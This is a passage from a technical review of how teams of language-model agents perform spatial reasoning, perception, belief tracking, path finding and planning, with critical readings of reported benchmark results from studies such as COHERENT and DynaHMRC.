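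The model can also leave things out. Its paragraph puts the dense forest to the north and northwest but omits about ten cells of dense forest to the northeast. A planner using the paragraph to choose a route would not know about them. Unrevealed cells are another risk, because the prompt instructs the model to ignore them. The example paragraph limits its claim to "no immediate signs of fire" within the visible range. If a later message shortens that to "no fire in the north", it wrongly presents an unexplored area as safe.

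Hyun and colleagues describe the module as accurate and reliable based on their observations, which are weaker evidence than a measured error rate. Their four team designs scored poorly on levels that call for spatial reasoning, averaging 0.16 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even lower on levels that call for sharing observations, averaging 0.07 to 0.18. On the larger scouting level, where five drones search a map 250 cells wide, no design ever got a drone over the fire. The scores reflect perception, planning and teamwork together, so it's impossible to tell from them how many failures began with a bad paragraph from the module. Somebody using a similar module could find out by comparing the coordinates in each paragraph with the simulator's records. A simpler fix is to have ordinary code list the coordinates and leave only the general description to the model.

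### The same team on a larger map

*When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026) tested the same team on the same task and changed only the map. Three agents had to find and defuse five bombs in a building of rooms and corridors. Each agent received the whole map as text every turn, but could see a bomb only from inside the same room. The agents shared what they found in a public chat, and one could call another whose tool it needed. Two bombs had one phase, two had two, and one had three. Each phase was worth 10 points, so the maximum score was 90. Each run lasted at most 100 rounds.

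| Model | Rooms | Valid actions | Rounds used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 5 | 94% | 13 | 90 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 97% | 14 | 90 |
| o4-mini | 16 | 99% | 20 | 90 |
| o4-mini | 53 | 95% | 79 | 83 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 90% | 100 | 20 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 91% | 14 | 90 |
| o3-mini | 53 | 87% | 91 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 63% | 19 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53 | 13% | 100 | 7 |

There were three agents throughout, so adding teammates can't explain o4-mini's fall from 90 to 20. Illegal moves can't explain much of it either, because 90% of o4-mini's actions were still valid on the largest map. Llama-3.1-70B had a more basic problem, with about seven in eight of its actions invalid on 53 rooms.

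Gama and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' decline to planning over long map descriptions, which is plausible, but a larger map also takes more work to search. Three agents that each enter one new room per round need at least 33 rounds to see 100 rooms, even if they never turn back. They must then inspect the bombs, meet and cut wires, but the limit stayed at 100 rounds. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the map, but doesn't separate the difficulty of reading it from the difficulty of searching the building. Running a hand-written search program on the same maps would show how much of the decline was unavoidable. The averages are also multiples of one third, which suggests about three runs per setting, so the exact scores could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

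The maze experiments offer some support for the planning explanation, because the models didn't have to search for anything. For all three models, the success rate on whole routes fell to nearly zero by 10×10 cells. On much larger mazes, the same models still answered 30% to 75% of single questions, such as which way is open from a given cell, correctly. Some of those scores are barely better than guessing, which would give 25% or 50% depending on the question. Jiang and colleagues examined the first mistake in each failed route and found that 59% of these mistakes involved a wrong turn at a junction, 39% a misreading of the immediate surroundings, and 1% the general direction.

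They then had a program walk the corridors and prompted the model only at junctions, telling it that it had reached one. GPT-4o's success rate rose by up to 92 percentage points on medium-sized mazes, but most of the improvement had disappeared at 30×30. For a team of agents in a building, this suggests letting the model choose which room to go to and having a route-finding program handle the steps.

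All of these models are old by now. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B date from 2024, and o3-mini and o4-mini from early 2025. Sandfuchs and colleagues tested GPT-5, also from 2025, as a single agent on one size of map. Late-2026 models may well handle 100 rooms, but these experiments can't show whether they do, or at what size a team of them would start to struggle.

### What models still misread in images

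Camera images remove the need to describe a scene in words, but the model has to recognise what is in them. In the household tests of Liu and colleagues, each of an agent's four camera views is 256 pixels wide and spans 90 degrees, so a mug 8 centimetres wide is about three pixels across from three metres away.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 questions that most people find easy. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, though a majority was to be expected because 58% of the questions include an image. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects, at 23%. Embodied agents constantly have to make spatial judgments and count objects. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed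 to 16% of the failed cases.

Longer reasoning improved vision scores only slightly. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. These scores count a group of four similar questions only if the model answers all four correctly in each of four attempts. By the same measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% on vision and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62%.

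Consistency matters because a team reads so many views. If a model reads 98% of views correctly and its errors are independent, three agents that each read 20 views would finish a job without a misreading only about 30% of the time. Most misreadings needn't ruin the job, because an agent can often look again from another angle, but it needs some reason to doubt its first reading.

These questions were chosen to be hard for at least some models, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary rooms. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) selected its images more strictly, keeping only questions that three people had all answered correctly and then removing those that models found too easy. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the remaining questions within three tries, although it had answered 97% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try. Counting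 was again a weakness, and no model scored above 27.5% on it.

Models can also misread map images. In *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (2026), a model chose a robot's destination from an annotated map image, and some attempts failed because it mistook a corridor for a room or misjudged the sizes of rooms. On a different task, where a text file listed the objects and their locations, both models tested succeeded in all 30 trials. The tasks differ too much to compare the formats fairly, but there is little reason to make a model extract a list of objects from an image if a reliable list already exists.

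### Written beliefs

The household agents keep a written memory of what they have seen from one step to the next. For each room, it records how far the agent has explored, which relevant objects are there and which containers it has checked. It also has space for teammates' locations and a summary of what they have said. The model rewrites the memory after each action, with instructions to keep only its current belief and to correct anything that new information contradicts.

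The entries for objects don't record who saw the object or when. Suppose the first agent sees the mug on the desk at step 3, and the second carries it to the kitchen at step 5. At step 30 the first agent's memory still has the mug on the desk, in the same form as something it saw a moment ago. If the agent knew the entry was 27 steps old, it might ask about the mug before walking back to the desk. *Belief Memory* (2026) argues more generally that such memories turn partial evidence into settled facts.

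Each bomb-defusal agent also kept a written record of its beliefs about its own position, the known bombs, the tools and its teammates' locations. Gama and colleagues point out that inconsistencies can build up in this record because a language model writes each update. If a model copied an entry correctly 99% of the time and never repaired a mistake, the entry would have a 61% chance of still being correct after 50 rewrites and a 37% chance after 100.

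Sandfuchs and colleagues found that including many earlier maps in the prompt confused the models and led them to walk in loops, so the researchers showed the models only the current map and the one before it.

Each agent has its own memory, and these memories can differ. In the example above, the first agent's memory records the mug on the desk, the second's records it in the kitchen, and a third agent that has never entered either room has no record of it. None of the agents has made a reasoning error, but any plan that assumes a common map will fail for at least one of them. Agents can also disagree because they interpret the same object differently. Exchanging messages can resolve these differences or spread a mistake to the whole team.

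In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) propose a way to measure whether talking helps. They represent each agent's beliefs as a graph and check whether the graphs become more alike over time, whether messages contain something the partner lacks, and whether the sender accounts for what the partner already knows. Their household teams have only two agents, but in a team of three, two members can agree while the third has outdated beliefs.

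### When the starting information is missing or false

By default, Liu and colleagues tell their agents where the task's objects may be. To find out how much this matters, they removed the locations in one test and added 30% false ones in another. The table shows success rates on parallel tasks for one agent, then for two.

| Model | Correct locations | False ones added | No locations |
|---|---|---|---|
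| GPT-5-mini | 91% → 92% | 76% → 82% | 32% → 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58% → 75% | 54% → 70% | 22% → 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85% → 89% | 78% → 81% | 29% → 29% |

Missing locations reduced success far more than false ones did, and adding a second agent recovered little of the loss. The true losses are probably larger than the table suggests, because the teams with false or missing locations shared 80 steps instead of the standard 60. Adding more than two agents didn't solve the problem. Without locations, Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded on 22% of tasks with one agent, 29% with three and 22% with four.

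Liu and colleagues conclude that a second agent brings its largest relative gain when some locations are false. The table clearly supports this only for GPT-5-mini. For the two Qwen models, the relative gains are nearly the same with correct and with false locations. Their main results also give higher two-agent success rates with correct locations, at 80% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 94% for Qwen3.5-9B. By those figures, both Qwen models gain more from a second agent when the locations are correct. It seems safer to conclude only that two agents still help when some locations are false.

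Descriptions of what the objects look like mattered less than their locations. With locations available, removing the descriptions lowered GPT-5-mini's two-agent success from 92% to 86% and left Qwen3-VL-32B at 80%. Without locations, Qwen3-VL-32B did slightly worse with descriptions (26%) than without them (34%). Liu and colleagues suspect that models with weaker vision use a description to pick out the wrong, similar-looking object. The gap between 26% and 34% is eight tasks out of 96, so it may not replicate.

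### Fixed sensors

To reduce searching, a team could use sensors that are already in the building. In *IndoorR2X*, Yang, Teotia and colleagues (2026) tried this with three robots in simulated homes, and briefly with real robots. Fixed cameras covered about half of each home. A vision model turned their footage into time-stamped text, and a central hub merged this with what the robots saw. A single planner, GPT-4.1, used this shared record to assign actions to all three robots, so there were no separate maps to reconcile.

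For each object, the hub stores its position, its room, the container it is in, and properties such as whether it is open or switched on. The container matters because a robot may have an apple's exact position but be unable to reach it until somebody opens the fridge. The hub also stores the source of the information and the time of the last update, which the household memory lacks.

| Information available | Success rate | Actions | Distance travelled |
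|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot's own view | 66% | 186 | 137 m |
| All robots' views, shared | 92% | 116 | 99 m |
| Shared views and fixed cameras | 92% | 108 | 88 m |
| The same, cameras 5 steps late | 90% | 111 | 95 m |
| The same, cameras 10 steps late | 87% | 116 | 101 m |

The gain in success came entirely from sharing what the robots saw. The cameras then shortened the distance travelled by 11%, because robots could go straight to objects that none of them had seen. When camera reports arrived ten steps late, the robots travelled slightly further than they had without cameras, and success was five points lower. The drop in success may be partly due to chance, but old information can evidently do as much harm as good if the planner treats it as current.

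Yang, Teotia and colleagues also tested two kinds of sensor failure. Even when the cameras missed every object, the success rate stayed at 92%, though the robots travelled further. False reports about devices, such as that one was off when it was on, steadily lowered the success rate.

This looks like the opposite of the household results, where missing information was worse than false information. The difference is probably in how easily the agents could recover. The household teams had few steps, so a long search meant failure, whereas the robots could keep going until they had finished or failed too often. The errors also differed. An agent that follows a false location finds an empty shelf and can try the next place on the list, but a planner that wrongly believes the television is already off has no reason to send a robot there, so nobody discovers the mistake. Yang, Teotia and colleagues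 recommend having a robot verify doubtful reports, and the reports most worth checking are those that would make the team skip a job.

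## Moving several agents through the same space

An agent that knows exactly where the diamond is can still get stuck behind a teammate in a doorway. Researchers study this problem separately as multi-agent path finding. Every agent has a start and a goal on a shared map, and the task is to find routes on which all of them arrive without colliding. Write πᵢ(t) for the cell that agent i occupies at step t. At each step an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and any two agents i and j must satisfy two conditions:

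πᵢ(t) ≠ πⱼ(t) (they never share a cell)

not both πᵢ(t + 1) = πⱼ(t) and πⱼ(t + 1) = πᵢ(t) (they never swap places)

An agent that reaches its goal stays there, and may block others. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* that papers differ in their exact rules and in what they minimise. They usually minimise either the sum of all agents' costs or the makespan, the time when the last agent arrives. The example below uses the sum of arrival times, and lets an agent enter a cell in the same step that another leaves it.

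### A crossing with two agents, then three

```
#  #  N  #  #
1  2  3  4  5
#  #  S  #  #
```

A corridor runs from cell 1 to cell 5, and a side passage crosses it at cell 3. Agent A wants to go from cell 2 to cell 5, which takes three steps. Agent B wants to go from N to S, the side-passage cells on either side of cell 3, which takes two. If both set off at once, they collide in cell 3 at step 1. Either agent can avoid the collision by waiting one step, which raises their combined total from 5 steps to 6.

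A third agent, C, starts in cell 1, right behind A, and must reach cell 4. Its shortest route takes three steps, so the three agents would take 8 steps in total if none had to wait. A and B still collide in cell 3, and both repairs that worked for the pair now fail. If A waits, C runs into it in cell 2. If B waits, A gets through, but B then enters cell 3 at the same step as C. The shortest plans for all three take 10 steps in total, counting waits. In one of them, A and C each wait a step while B crosses.

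### Conflict-based search

The classical method for finding such a plan is conflict-based search, which Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015) describe in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding*. It works on two levels. The lower level finds the shortest route for a single agent that obeys a list of bans, such as "A may not be in cell 3 at step 1". As *CBS-Budget (CBSB)* (2022) explains, this search runs over pairs of place and time, so waiting is simply a move to the same place one step later. The upper level keeps a list of candidate plans and decides which bans to add. On the example it goes like this:

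1. Plan each agent alone. The total is 8, and A and B collide in cell 3 at step 1.
2. Make two copies of this plan. In one copy, ban A from cell 3 at step 1, so that A waits. In the other, ban B, so that B waits. Each copy costs 9.
3. Take the copy in which A waits. A and C collide in cell 2 at step 1, so split again. Banning C makes it wait too, which gives a plan without collisions at a cost of 10. Banning A forces it back into cell 1, where it swaps places with C. That plan also costs 10 and still contains a collision.
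4. The copy in which B waits costs only 9, so it might still lead to something better than 10. B and C collide in cell 3 at step 2. Banning either one gives a collision-free plan that costs 10.
5. Nothing cheaper than 10 is left on the list, so return one of the collision-free plans.

Splitting never discards the best solution. A and B can't both be in cell 3 at step 1, so every valid plan obeys at least one of the two bans and remains possible in that copy, as *Conflict-Based Search for Connected Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2020) sets out. Adding bans can lengthen the best plan but never shorten it. Once the shortest plan on the list is free of collisions, no other valid plan can be shorter.

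This guarantee can take a long time to compute. Every split replaces one candidate with two, so if the search has to split every candidate 20 levels deep, it produces about a million. *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2026) lists nine versions of the problem, most of them NP-hard to solve optimally, which means no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Planners for large fleets therefore often accept good routes instead of optimal ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, Choe (2026) trained a policy that uses no language model and moves 10,000 agents in under 10 milliseconds per step.

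Conflict-based search also assumes a complete map and exact timing. In the plan where A and C wait, if B starts just one step late, it hits A in cell 3.

### The 2024 test of language models

*Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded Yet* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could plan every agent's path by itself. The model received the map and all positions as text and chose each agent's next move. If a rule-based checker reported a collision, the model tried again. A run failed if the plan took more than three times the optimal number of steps, or if the model failed five times in a row to correct a single step.

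| Map | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 8×8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Rooms, 32×32 | 100% | 80% | 20% | – |
| Maze, 32×32 | 0% | – | – | – |

Each setting had only five scenarios, so each scenario counts for 20 percentage points. When the model had to write the whole plan in one response, it nearly always failed, even with two agents on the empty map.

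In 77% of the failed runs, the agents went back and forth in one part of the map, and in nearly all the others they took overly long detours. Collisions rarely ended a run, and only one run failed because the model could not correct a step. The checker made the moves legal but did not help the model make progress. The model failed on the maze even with just two agents, which suggests that much of the trouble was ordinary navigation rather than teamwork.

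Chen, Koenig and Dilkina name three causes: weak reasoning, limited context and a poor grasp of where the obstacles are. As an example of weak reasoning, they show a small crossing where the model sent an agent on a detour when it only had to wait one step. On large or complex maps, the context limit forced the program to restart the prompt every 7 to 10 steps. The model then had no record of the dead ends it had already visited, which seems the most likely explanation for the oscillation. With four agents in the rooms, a GPT-4 version with a shorter context had a success rate of 60% rather than 80%, but it was also an older model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context length. Listing each agent's legal moves raised success with four agents from 60% to 80%, but that is a difference of one scenario, so the evidence on obstacles is also thin.

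### What changed with reasoning models and training

In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) gave a similar job to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. Nine robots had to cross a 16×16 grid within 48 steps. The model wrote complete routes in advance, a program scored them, and the model could then improve them over many attempts. A single agent routing all nine robots produced a final plan that got every robot across without collisions in 39 of 40 runs. A team of three agents, each routing three robots, did so in all 40. These results are much better than those from 2024, but the map that the paper describes in detail has only three small blocks of wall, so they are little evidence of how well the method would work in rooms and mazes.

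Rejecting bad proposals is evidently not enough to prevent collisions. An agent also has to learn which robot its own would hit and where that robot is going. In the main version, when the program found a collision with a teammate's robot, the agent saw that robot's current route. When Ilin and Richtárik removed this information but still checked every proposed change, only 2 of 20 runs ended safely. In 13 of the 20, every agent soon had the shortest possible routes for its own robots and saw nothing to improve, so the plan stopped changing while it still contained collisions.

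The results look much worse when models get a single try on crowded maps. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on grids where 10% to 50% of cells were holes. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on cases with only two agents. Between rounds of training, the model analysed its own failures and chose the mix of maps for the next round. The table shows the share of responses in which all routes were valid, averaged over the six grid sizes (5×5 to 10×10) used for all three team sizes.

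| Model | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on two agents | 47% | 30% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 24% | 14% |
| Grok 4.2 | 30% | 19% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 14% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9% | 2% | 1% |

Training on pairs of agents improved performance in larger teams, and a small model trained this way outscored four much larger ones. Still, every model's score fell by more than half when the number of agents rose from three to five. The large models might do better if allowed more reasoning, but Chen, Li and colleagues don't report how much they allowed.

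A smaller test in Rastogi (2026), *Tensor-Coord*, supports the same conclusion. A language model plans each robot's moves separately on a 5×5 grid, then a program finds the conflicts and describes them in words for the model's next attempt. The resulting plans were conflict-free in 100% of cases with two robots, 80% with three and 60% with four. These percentages could come from as few as five cases per team size, so the exact rate of decline means little.

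Having several models discuss complete plans may not solve the problem either. *MASTraceBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on six tasks, including path finding, and found that the final answer rarely beat the best initial proposal.

### Which part of the job to give the model

Letting the model pick every step is the most flexible arrangement, because adding a rule such as "keep clear of the wet floor" takes only another line in the prompt. It is also the slowest. GPT-4 Turbo typically needed 15 to 30 seconds per step in 2024, so a 48-step journey would have taken 12 to 24 minutes. Newer models may answer faster, but they would have to be more than a thousand times faster to match Choe's policy. Without a checker, nothing prevents collisions, and in the 2023 warehouse tests a collision ended the run.

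A language model can choose only each agent's destination, once per journey, and leave the routes to a planner. This is safe only if the planner handles all the agents together. In *CollisionGAT* (2026), each agent plans its own route around the walls, and the routes still cross. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina object to using a planner at all, arguing that if it already resolves the conflicts between agents, it has solved the problem without any contribution from the language model. That is true of pure path finding, where the goals are given. In a household or a forest fire, someone must first decide where each agent goes, and a language model can be useful for that.

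The model can still choose destinations that leave the planner with no solution. In the example, an agent sent to stand in cell 3 blocks both the corridor and the side passage. The planner then has to report to the model that no route exists and which agent is in the way, so that the model can choose a better destination.

A third possibility is for the model to propose and for ordinary code to check. Mandi, Jain and Song (2023), in *RoCo*, do this for robot arms. After the arms' models have discussed the job, the last speaker writes down one action for each arm, and a program runs up to five checks in order:

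1. Is the plan in the right format?
2. Does it respect the rules of the task and each arm's abilities?
3. Can each arm reach its target position?
4. Would the arms collide in those positions?
5. If the plan includes points along the way, are they reachable, free of collisions and evenly spaced?

If a check fails, the program adds the reason to every agent's prompt, and the discussion starts again. If the plan passes, a motion planner searches for movements of all the arms at once. This stage is necessary because two arms can collide on the way to their end positions, even if those positions are good.

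Teams did better when they were told why their plans were rejected. Across the six tasks, teams given the reasons succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 56% for teams whose rejected plans were discarded without explanation, even though the latter had twice as many rounds. Most of the gain came from two tasks, making a sandwich (from 35% to 80%) and sorting cubes (from 53% to 93%). With feedback and up to five attempts, GPT-4 also found paths for three agents through a small three-dimensional grid in 87% of 30 runs, but Mandi and colleagues found that it did worse as they enlarged the grid and added obstacles.

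Checking a movement in advance doesn't guarantee safety. The program can only check the scene as it is recorded, and RoCo's arms then carry out the whole movement without correcting it, so they won't adjust to a hand that enters the workspace after the check. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves time by letting each arm start its action while a server looks for conflicts and sends stop commands. However, an arm may already be moving when the command arrives.

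For most teams, it seems sensible by default to have the model choose destinations and a joint planner work out the routes. For robot arms, where the choice of action is hard to separate from the geometry, it makes more sense to have the model propose actions and then check them. Letting a model pick every step is hard to justify unless the purpose is to test the model.

### Blocked corridors, deadlock and endless yielding

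In a deadlock, each agent waits for another to move and none of them can. Agents can also keep moving without getting anywhere, which is usually called livelock. The table shows how these failures would look in a log from the example map, with one agent trying to go east from cell 1 to cell 5.

| Failure | Agent going east | Other agent | Actions they request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked corridor | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 (its goal) | one keeps requesting cell 3; the other is finished |
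| Deadlock | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | each requests the other's cell |
| Endless yielding | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | both choose to wait |
| Yielding with movement | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | both retreat, then both return |

Agents stand still in each of the first three cases, so their positions alone can't distinguish these cases. The log also has to record what each agent requested and whether the checker refused it. Unless the log includes an agent's reason for waiting, an agent that correctly waits beside a heavy block for two teammates looks the same as one that is stuck.

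The remedies differ too. A finished agent has to leave its goal for a moment. In the deadlock, one agent must step into N or S to let the other pass. Endless yielding needs a rule that treats the two agents differently, because copies of the same model in mirror-image situations may well both keep yielding. A fixed order of priority gets one of them moving, but it can leave the lowest-ranked agent waiting forever in heavy traffic. *CollisionGAT* avoids this by favouring the agent that has waited longest.

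*LLMDR* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find stuck agents. A trained path-finding policy first simulates the next 16 steps. The language model receives the positions from the first four steps for agents that never reach their goals and for others nearby. It checks these for "no movement" or "wandering", then groups stuck agents that are close together. If any agent in a group is still far from its goal, the one with the furthest to go becomes the leader and the others yield. If all are near their goals, they spread out from the centre of the group. A standard algorithm, rather than the language model, chooses the moves by passing priority along. An agent that blocks one with higher priority inherits that priority and tries to get out of the way. If it can't, the algorithm tries a different move.

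In a simulated warehouse with 64 agents, combining a language model with the priority algorithm raised the success rates of three trained policies from 1% to 83%, from 14% to 74% and from 6% to 68%. With four agents, the policies already succeeded at least 99% of the time, so a small test would have shown almost none of the problem. The priority algorithm may account for much of the improvement, and a few lines of code could also detect that an agent has stood still for four steps without having reached its goal. A language model is more likely to be worth using when the reason for waiting is in the agents' messages, which a rule about positions can't take into account.

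## Choosing who makes the plan and who gets which job

Before a route planner can bring agents to their destinations, the system has to decide where each agent goes and what it does there. It can leave this to a central model, to the agents' own models as peers, or to a hybrid of the two. Peer planning did worst of the three in a 2023 comparison, but better than central planning in one from 2026. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the systems that did best all combined a shared plan with models that each handled one robot.

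### One planning round in four designs

Take a warehouse aisle with five marked spots in a row. Robot A is at spot 2, robot B is at spot 4, and both have a reason to move to spot 3. Robot C is next to a box it can pick up, and robot D can put down the box it is carrying. Chen and colleagues, whose warehouse runs ended at any collision, compared four ways of choosing everybody's next action:

- **Peer planning.** A's model receives the state of the warehouse, the actions open to each robot and a record of earlier steps. It writes a comment, for example that A should move to spot 3. B's model receives the same information plus A's comment, and so on around the team. The dialogue ends when one of the models writes "EXECUTE" followed by an action for every robot.
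- **Peer planning from a central draft.** A central model first writes an action for every robot. The robots' models see this draft in their prompts and then hold the same kind of dialogue.
- **Central planning.** One model writes an action for every robot, without any dialogue.
- **Central planning with checks.** A central model writes an action for every robot, and each robot's model agrees or objects. If the plan sends both A and B to spot 3, B's model can point this out. The central model then revises the plan, perhaps by making B wait, and the checks repeat until every model agrees.

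In all four designs, a rule-based program then checks the plan's format and whether each action is available. It doesn't check for collisions, so a plan that sends A and B to the same spot goes ahead unless one of the models detects the conflict. The robots carry out one step, and planning starts again.

The table lists the number of model calls per round, assuming that every robot has something to do, each robot speaks once per pass, and the program accepts the plan.

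| Design | Calls for n robots | 4 robots | 32 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peer, one pass | n | 4 | 32 |
| Peer from a central draft, one pass | n + 1 | 5 | 33 |
| Central with checks, all agree | n + 1 | 5 | 33 |
| Central with checks, one revision | 2(n + 1) | 10 | 66 |

The actual number of calls can be lower in the two hybrid designs, because only robots with an action in the current step take part. If 8 of 32 robots have an action, a checked plan needs 9 calls. Designs that use the same number of calls can also have different delays. In a dialogue, each model has to wait for the previous speaker, so 32 comments take 32 calls in a row. Checks of a finished plan don't depend on each other, so they could run at the same time, which would cut the wait to about two calls.

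### Results with GPT-4 and up to 32 robots

Each success rate below covers 40 runs with GPT-4, which Chen and colleagues pooled over all four team sizes.

| Task | Peer | Peer from a central draft | Central | Central with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box moving (BoxNet1) | 25% | 52.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Box moving through corners (BoxNet2) | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Warehouse | 0% | 5% | 15% | 62.5% |
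| Box lifting | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 100% |

The designs rank in the same order on every task, but the gaps between them vary. The checks added 30 and 47.5 percentage points to central planning in BoxNet2 and the warehouse, the only tasks where collisions are possible. On the other two tasks they added only 7.5 and 10 points, or three and four runs out of 40. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from catching collisions, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. The study didn't test a central planner with such code, so it doesn't show how much the robots' models would have added to one.

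On the easier tasks, central planning without checks did about as well as central planning with checks when there were few robots, but it fell behind as the teams grew. In the warehouse, it did worse at every team size.

Peer planning failed mostly because the dialogues went on too long. The models repeated what others had written or kept proposing the same action, and successful box-lifting runs took about 37 times as many calls as with a central planner. The GPT-4 version of the time could handle only 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) at once, and a run failed if the dialogue grew past that limit, which partly explains the 0% scores. Newer models accept far longer prompts, but that wouldn't by itself stop the repetition.

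Success also depended heavily on how much history the planner's prompt included. Normally the prompt listed earlier states and actions but left out the dialogue. When Chen and colleagues removed this history from the checked design, success in box lifting dropped from 100% to 0%. The boxes' weights were hidden, so the models needed a record of failed lifts to learn from. Adding the full dialogue also lowered success on all four tasks.

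Every model in these tests had information about the whole environment, except for the weights. B's model had the same information about the aisle as the central model, so its check only reviewed the same facts again. In a flat where each agent sees one room, the agent's own model may have information that no other model has, and these experiments can't show how much that would help.

A further trial used simulated robot arms to put boxes into bowls of the same colour. A vision model supplied the objects' positions, and boxes could slip out of the grippers. Central planning succeeded in all ten runs with three arms and all ten with six, both with and without checks. With six arms, it took about a third more steps without checks. Because both designs succeeded in every run, the trial gives little evidence about which to use for a harder task.

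### COHERENT: a central planner that hears back

The warehouse robots were all alike. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *COHERENT*, built a planner for teams of quadrotors, robot dogs and fixed robot arms. In their main example, the team has to move an apple from a low coffee table to a high dining table. The dog can't reach the high table and the arm can't leave its place, so the apple has to travel by quadrotor. The system works in a cycle:

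1. A central model reads the observations of all the robots and divides the job into parts. The dog will pick up the apple and give it to the quadrotor, the quadrotor will fly it across, and the arm will put it on the table.
2. It sends the next part to one robot.
3. That robot's own model chooses an action from a list, which a program has generated from the robot's abilities and current state.
4. The robot's model reports whether the part is finished, only partly done or impossible, and gives a reason.
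5. The central model uses the report to revise the plan.

Liu, Tang and colleagues call this design centralized, but it is a hybrid, because each robot's model chooses actions and sends back corrections. They compared it with simpler designs on 40 tasks, using a January 2024 version of GPT-4 throughout. A task counted as a success if the robots finished it in at most twice the optimal number of steps.

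| Design | One robot type (10 tasks) | Two types (15) | Three types (15) | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer, one round of dialogue | 70% | 47% | 67% | 60% |
| Peer, two rounds | 50% | 27% | 40% | 37.5% |
| Central, one model | 90% | 53% | 53% | 62.5% |
| COHERENT | 90% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |

The single central model did as well as COHERENT when all the robots were of one type. It fell behind only when jobs had to be matched to robots with different bodies, where the robots' feedback should help most.

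More dialogue made peer planning worse, partly because models treated proposed actions as already done. In one case, the robot dog's model proposed putting the apple in the quadrotor's basket. The quadrotor's model then proposed taking off, although the apple was still in the dog's gripper. But Liu, Tang and colleagues think the main problem was that the models had too little information about the other robots' abilities and surroundings to judge what those robots should do.

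COHERENT gives work to one robot at a time. This causes no delay in the apple example, where each robot has to wait for the previous one anyway, but in a job that several robots could share, all but one would stand idle.

### DynaHMRC: peers with an elected leader

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DynaHMRC*, argue for the opposite approach. Their teams have two to four robots, which can include a fixed arm, a wheeled robot with an arm, a wheeled robot without one, and a drone. The robots must find objects in a simulated home, then pack them into a tray, sort coloured solids or make sandwiches. Before they start, each robot's model describes what its robot can do. Each model then proposes a division of the work and makes a case for leading the team, and all the models vote. If there is still a tie after three rounds, a separate model decides.

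From then on, each robot's model chooses its own actions from what its robot sees, its recent history, the messages it has received and the leader's plan. At fixed intervals, the robots' models summarise their progress and the leader's model updates the plan. This is mostly peer planning, since the leader doesn't choose anybody's actions, but the shared plan helps considerably. When nothing changed during the task, the best version's success rate fell from 85% to 72% without a leader, and to 52% without feedback on whether actions had worked.

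Who leads seems to matter less. When Yu and colleagues replaced half the votes in the packing task with random ones, success rates fell by at most six points, and by one point or less in most settings.

They then compared DynaHMRC with COHERENT, using GPT-4o for both. Each cell in the table gives COHERENT's success rate first and DynaHMRC's second. Team sizes are those after any change, and each rate in the last two rows is an average over two different teams.

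| Condition | 2 robots | 3 robots | 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 65% / 80% | 53% / 80% | 56% / 86% |
| The goal changes | 61% / 86% | 36% / 74% | 56% / 90% |
| Some areas close | – | 62% / 78% | 74% / 92% |
| A robot joins | – | 70% / 76% | 57% / 78% |
| A robot leaves | 56% / 66% | 56% / 53% | – |

DynaHMRC was ahead in almost every comparison. Yu and colleagues also state that COHERENT gets worse as the number of robots grows, but the table doesn't support this. COHERENT's success rate fell with team size when a robot joined, rose when areas closed, and stayed the same when a robot left. In the other two rows it was lowest with three robots and recovered at least partly with four. The first row seems to be based on 54, 81 and 27 runs, so even the drop from 65% to 53% could be due to chance. Larger teams also had more kinds of robot, which made some jobs easier. Two to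 four robots is also a narrow range for a claim about scaling.

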